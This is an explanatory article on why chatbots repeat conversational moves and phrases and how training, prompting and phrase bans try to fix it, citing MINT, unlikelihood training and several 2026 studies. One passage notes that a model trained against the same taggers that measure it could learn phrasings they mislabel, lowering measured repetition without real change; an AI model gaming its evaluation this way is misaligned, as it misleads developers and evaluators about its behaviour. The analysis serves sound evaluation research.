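In one small experiment, a model did well on its training data but used the targeted figure of speech more often in new texts. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, the preprint on self-correcting phrases that Dolan reported on, tried to train the figure out of a model with 7 billion parameters, using 570 pairs of texts, one with the figure and one without. The model learned to prefer the plain version of the training pairs with high accuracy, but in new Italian texts its use of the figure rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words.

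### Rewarding a change of moves

Zhan and colleagues trained chatbots to vary their conversational moves, using a method they call MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). They worked with two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and with the 322 emotional-support conversations in which they had measured stickiness, the chance that a move in one reply recurs in the next. At each point where the chatbot has to reply, the training works as follows:

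1. The model writes eight candidate replies.
2. A reward model trained on more than 36,000 comparisons of counselling replies scores each candidate for quality.
3. Taggers label the moves in each candidate and in the previous recorded reply.
4. A formula scores how much the candidate's mix of moves departs from the previous reply's.
5. The program rescales both scores so that the best of the eight candidates gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds them. Candidates longer than 200 tokens lose part of the total.
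6. Training makes candidates that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The formula for novelty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D = Σ Qₖ log(Qₖ / Pₖ)

Here Qₖ is the share of move k in the new reply and Pₖ is its share in the previous one. To avoid division by zero, the researchers add 0.1 to every move's count before calculating the shares. They also cap D at 5.

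Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one of advice. If the new reply has the same mix, D is 0. If a question replaces the advice, D is 0.80. If two new moves replace both sentences, D is 1.60. In transcript B, the second and third replies would score 0, even though their wording is new.

Like stickiness, the formula compares each reply only with the one before it, so a chatbot could earn a high reward by alternating between two fixed routines. The rescaling can also exaggerate tiny differences. If the eight quality scores run from 4.50 to 4.52, the worst candidate still gets 0 and the best gets 1.

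### What the novelty reward changed

Zhan and colleagues tested the models at 315 points in 50 recorded conversations. A model judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each reply on six aspects of empathy, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for the 4B model.

| Reward used in training | Words per reply | Different moves per reply | Stickiness | Empathy |
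|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Quality | 205 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Quality and less predictable tokens | 149 | 5.57 | 0.57 | 4.58 |
| Quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Quality and variety within each reply | 197 | 8.83 | 0.86 | 3.49 |
| Quality, novelty and variety within each reply | 183 | 7.73 | 0.72 | 4.08 |

Training for quality alone made the model repeat its moves more, probably in part because its replies were longer and contained more moves. The novelty reward lowered stickiness to 0.42, but the model still used about as many different moves per reply as the untrained model, so using fewer moves does not fully explain the drop.

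The smaller model improved less. Its stickiness was 0.51 before training, 0.65 with the quality reward, and 0.51 with the novelty reward added. The novelty reward offset the increase from the quality reward but left the model as repetitive as before training.

Rewarding variety within each reply made replies more repetitive. The reward was the entropy of the reply's mix of moves, −Σ Qₖ log Qₖ, which is highest when all ten moves are equally common. The model learned to put nearly nine of the ten moves into every reply. Two replies that each contain nine of the ten moves must share at least eight, so high stickiness was unavoidable. The model also began to talk about itself, probably because self-disclosure is one of the ten moves. The judge's score for shifting the focus to the chatbot rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5.

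R1-Zero-Div, a 2025 method, combines a quality reward with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, which makes each token less predictable. Stickiness stayed at 0.57 on the 4B model and rose to 0.63 on the 1.7B model, so the more varied tokens did not lead to more varied moves.

All these results come from replay, so they do not show whether the trained models would fall into a loop in a live conversation. Zhan and colleagues explain that a live test would require distressed people to confide in an AI, which would need careful safeguards. But a simulated user like the one in the 50 conversations could have talked to the trained chatbots without putting anyone at risk.

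The same taggers supplied the reward and measured the result, so a model could learn phrasings that the taggers mislabel, and its measured stickiness would fall without any real change. The empathy scores are better evidence, because the judge was not the model that supplied the quality reward, and it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Still, no people rated the trained chatbots, and the judge may have favoured their replies for being more than twice as long as before.

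The training may also have strengthened one habit. On the 4B model, the average score for encouraging the user to say more rose from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5. At least 93% of replies must have scored 4 or 5 to produce that average, so the chatbot invited the user to elaborate almost every time. Training with the quality reward alone gave 4.85, so that reward is the likely source of the habit, and adding the novelty reward did not reduce it. A single stickiness score for ten moves can fall even when one of them starts to appear in nearly every reply.

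### Changing what the model learns

Older training methods worked on words. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the usual goal of predicting the next word and adds a penalty for words that would repeat earlier text. For each such word, the penalty is

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives the word. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so it falls mostly on repeats that the model was about to make. It could discourage the repeated phrases in transcript A, but it has no direct effect on the repeated moves in B.

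Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, study content that repeats across separate samples. They attribute much of the problem to fine-tuning data, which covers a narrower range of content than pretraining text. Models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models produced more varied output than smaller ones before post-training, but generally less varied output afterwards.

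Their remedy separates the choice of content from the way the model expresses it. In the first stage, each document begins with notes on its content, such as "TOPIC: family relationships", and the model learns to write both the notes and the document. In fine-tuning, the model sees a prompt, notes and a reply, but training adjusts it only on the reply. When the chatbot is in use, it writes its own notes and then a reply that follows them. If z stands for the notes, the probability of reply y to prompt x is

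Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z), summed over all possible notes

where R is the wide range of content from the first stage and Q is the helpful style from fine-tuning.

The researchers measured variety by having a model judge label stories by genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes, then calculating the entropy of the labels. With a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the entropy gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. This test favours the method because the labels describe much the same kind of content as the notes, but the method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on NoveltyBench and two other sets of prompts. The tests compared separate replies rather than successive turns. Only developers can use the method, since it changes training from the first stage.

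### The dispute over prompting

Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p sampling could produce enough variety without retraining the model. Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This let them raise the temperature to 2.0. Extreme similarity became less common, but most pairs of replies to the same prompt remained very similar. In their original paper, they concluded that solutions were "needed at the model training level", partly because users should not have to choose sampling settings.

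Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method does not show whether other remedies would work, and that Jiang and colleagues had not shown that any change in training would help. They also doubted that min-p was a fair test. They had earlier reanalysed human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p and found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

They then tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" across 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then pick a different one. They measured variety with the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the replies' embeddings vary in. With the poet prompt, the average effective rank of a single model's replies rose from 17.4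 to 28.9.

The number of ideas changed much less. A model labelled the main idea of each reply, and the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt, 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 with the prompt to avoid the obvious choice. Neither increase was statistically significant. The lower p-value was 0.39, which corresponds to 8 of 12 topics moving in the same direction in a sign test. At least 10 topics would have had to do so for significance, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

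The labels also became less reliable when the prompts changed. The labelling model could not assign 20% of replies to an idea with the plain prompt, and 39% to 45% with the strongest rewordings. Those replies might contain new ideas or just be unclear. Among the replies it could label, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, which is some evidence of real variety. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the replies.

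Their results show that changes made without retraining can affect measured diversity, but not that prompting is enough. Springer and colleagues found that asking a model for several different stories at once increased variety, but that post-trained models were still less varied than base models.

### Prompts that track earlier replies

Zhan and colleagues tried a prompt that defined the ten moves, listed those used in each earlier reply and asked for others. Rewording a single request does not give a chatbot this record of what it has already done in a conversation. They also tried verbalized sampling, in which the model writes several candidate replies and states a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed this method as a remedy for typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. Zhan and colleagues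 asked for five candidates and discarded any with a stated probability below 0.12.

| Method | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 4B | Empathy, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.51 | 3.60 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Prompt defining the moves | 0.45 | 3.90 | 0.52 | 3.88 |
| Prompt also listing moves already used | 0.40 | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Verbalized sampling with the plain prompt | 0.41 | 3.22 | 0.39 | 3.51 |
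| Training for quality and novelty | 0.51 | 4.54 | 0.42 | 4.67 |

Zhan and colleagues state that their trained model beat every alternative on both measures, but the prompt listing moves already used led to slightly lower stickiness than training on the 4B model and much lower stickiness on the 1.7B model. Training had a large advantage only in empathy. The prompt is a simple first step for anyone who can run a tagger during the conversation, though replay does not show whether it would keep working over many turns.

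Verbalized sampling lowered stickiness, but on the 4B model it also shortened replies from 75 words to 56 and reduced the number of different moves in each from 4.65 to 3.29, so there was less in each reply to repeat. Empathy fell as well. Zhan and colleagues suspect that models of this size are too small for the method. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had found that the method increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, with more capable models benefiting more. The poor results here may therefore not apply to a large commercial chatbot.

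### Suppressing a single phrase

Narrower remedies can be very effective against the habit they target. Boggia asked three Claude models for Italian texts, with and without a one-line instruction to avoid self-corrections such as "It is not X. It is Y". In speeches, the instruction cut the average rate of these self-corrections from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words, close to a human rate of about 14. Across the test, the two larger models stopped using them altogether, while the smallest only halved its use.

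A soft ban gives more control. Paech and colleagues describe a sampler that backs up when a listed phrase begins and makes that phrase less likely before choosing again. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", only 0.0005. The sampler then keeps "tapestry" because no alternative is likely enough. At one setting, the sampler suppressed listed phrases in 90% of ordinary writing but still allowed them when the prompt required them.

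### How the fault moves elsewhere

Removing a phrase does not necessarily make a chatbot less repetitive. Suppose it opens 60% of its replies with "That sounds really hard", 30% with "I'm so sorry to hear that" and 1% with each of ten other sentences. If a developer bans the most common opening and the others keep their relative frequencies, the second opening rises to 75%. The chance that two independently sampled replies open with the same sentence then rises from 0.45 to 0.57. An evaluation that checks only for the banned sentence would miss this increase and record a fall from 60% to zero.

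Training can also push a habit below its normal human rate. After the failed attempt with pairs, Boggia fine-tuned the same model on 797 plain texts, and its use of the figure fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. The training produced an adapter, a small set of added weights whose strength a developer can adjust. In a second test at three-quarters strength, the figure appeared 12.3 times per 10,000 words in argumentative texts, close to the estimated human rate of 12. At one-quarter strength, its use in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0, so the effect of a weaker setting is hard to predict.

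The human rate is uncertain. When two annotators checked the Italian detector, 82% of the passages it had flagged in model text were real self-corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. People therefore probably use self-correction less often than the detector suggests, and the adapter may have overcorrected by less than it seems. The experiment is still evidence of overcorrection, but Boggia did not measure whether the texts kept their content or whether other stock phrases became more common in place of the self-corrections.

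The best available evidence that models replace one repetitive habit with another comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search-optimisation services and benefits from attention to AI writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. In newer models, 11 well-known signs of AI writing were 21% to 50% weaker on average, depending on the model family. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people.

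GPT-6 Astra overused about 3,700 words and phrases, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the words and phrases overused by either model were overused by both. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The counts come from articles, so the models' habits may differ in conversation. The counts also do not show that penalties caused the change, since companies alter many parts of training between versions.

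OpenAI's attempt to stop its models overusing the word "goblin" shows why a narrow fix is risky even when the cause is known. The company removed the reward that had favoured the word and filtered its training data. A search of that data turned up the same kind of overuse with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for "goblin" alone would have missed the other overused words, and a filter for every creature would have removed legitimate uses of "frog". The fix also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

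### Testing beyond the training target

An evaluator should keep some measures out of training and hidden from the developers. For example, to test a chatbot trained with MINT, the evaluator could use a tagger with a different underlying model and a different list of moves, and compare each reply with each of the previous two.

A hidden measure becomes less useful each time developers choose a version by its results. If 20 versions are equally good, the best score among them will be about 1.9 standard errors above the average by luck alone. The evaluator should therefore retest the chosen version on new scenarios.

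Measuring several levels of repetition helps to show where a fault has gone.

| Change after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Listed phrases fall, but reused four-grams do not | New stock phrases have replaced the old ones |
| Reused four-grams fall, but stickiness does not | The chatbot rewords the same moves |
| Stickiness falls, but likeness to the reply two places earlier rises | The chatbot alternates between routines |
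| Every repetition score improves, but fewer questions get a correct answer | Variety has displaced needed content |

The evaluator should also rebuild the phrase list for each version and set the target for each phrase at the human rate for that kind of text. Boggia suggests dividing the model's rate D by the human rate H and averaging

|log(D / H)|

over several genres. Using a phrase twice as often as people and half as often both give 0.69, so overcorrection counts as an error too. The formula needs a small minimum value for D, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

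Finally, people who have not rated earlier versions should talk to the old and new chatbots without knowing which is which, and answer separate questions about repetition and preference. The two versions should give replies of similar length, because people may otherwise prefer one for its length. With 200 people, a 60% preference for the new version has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If most people notice less repetition but do not prefer the new version, the training has reduced repetition without improving the conversations.
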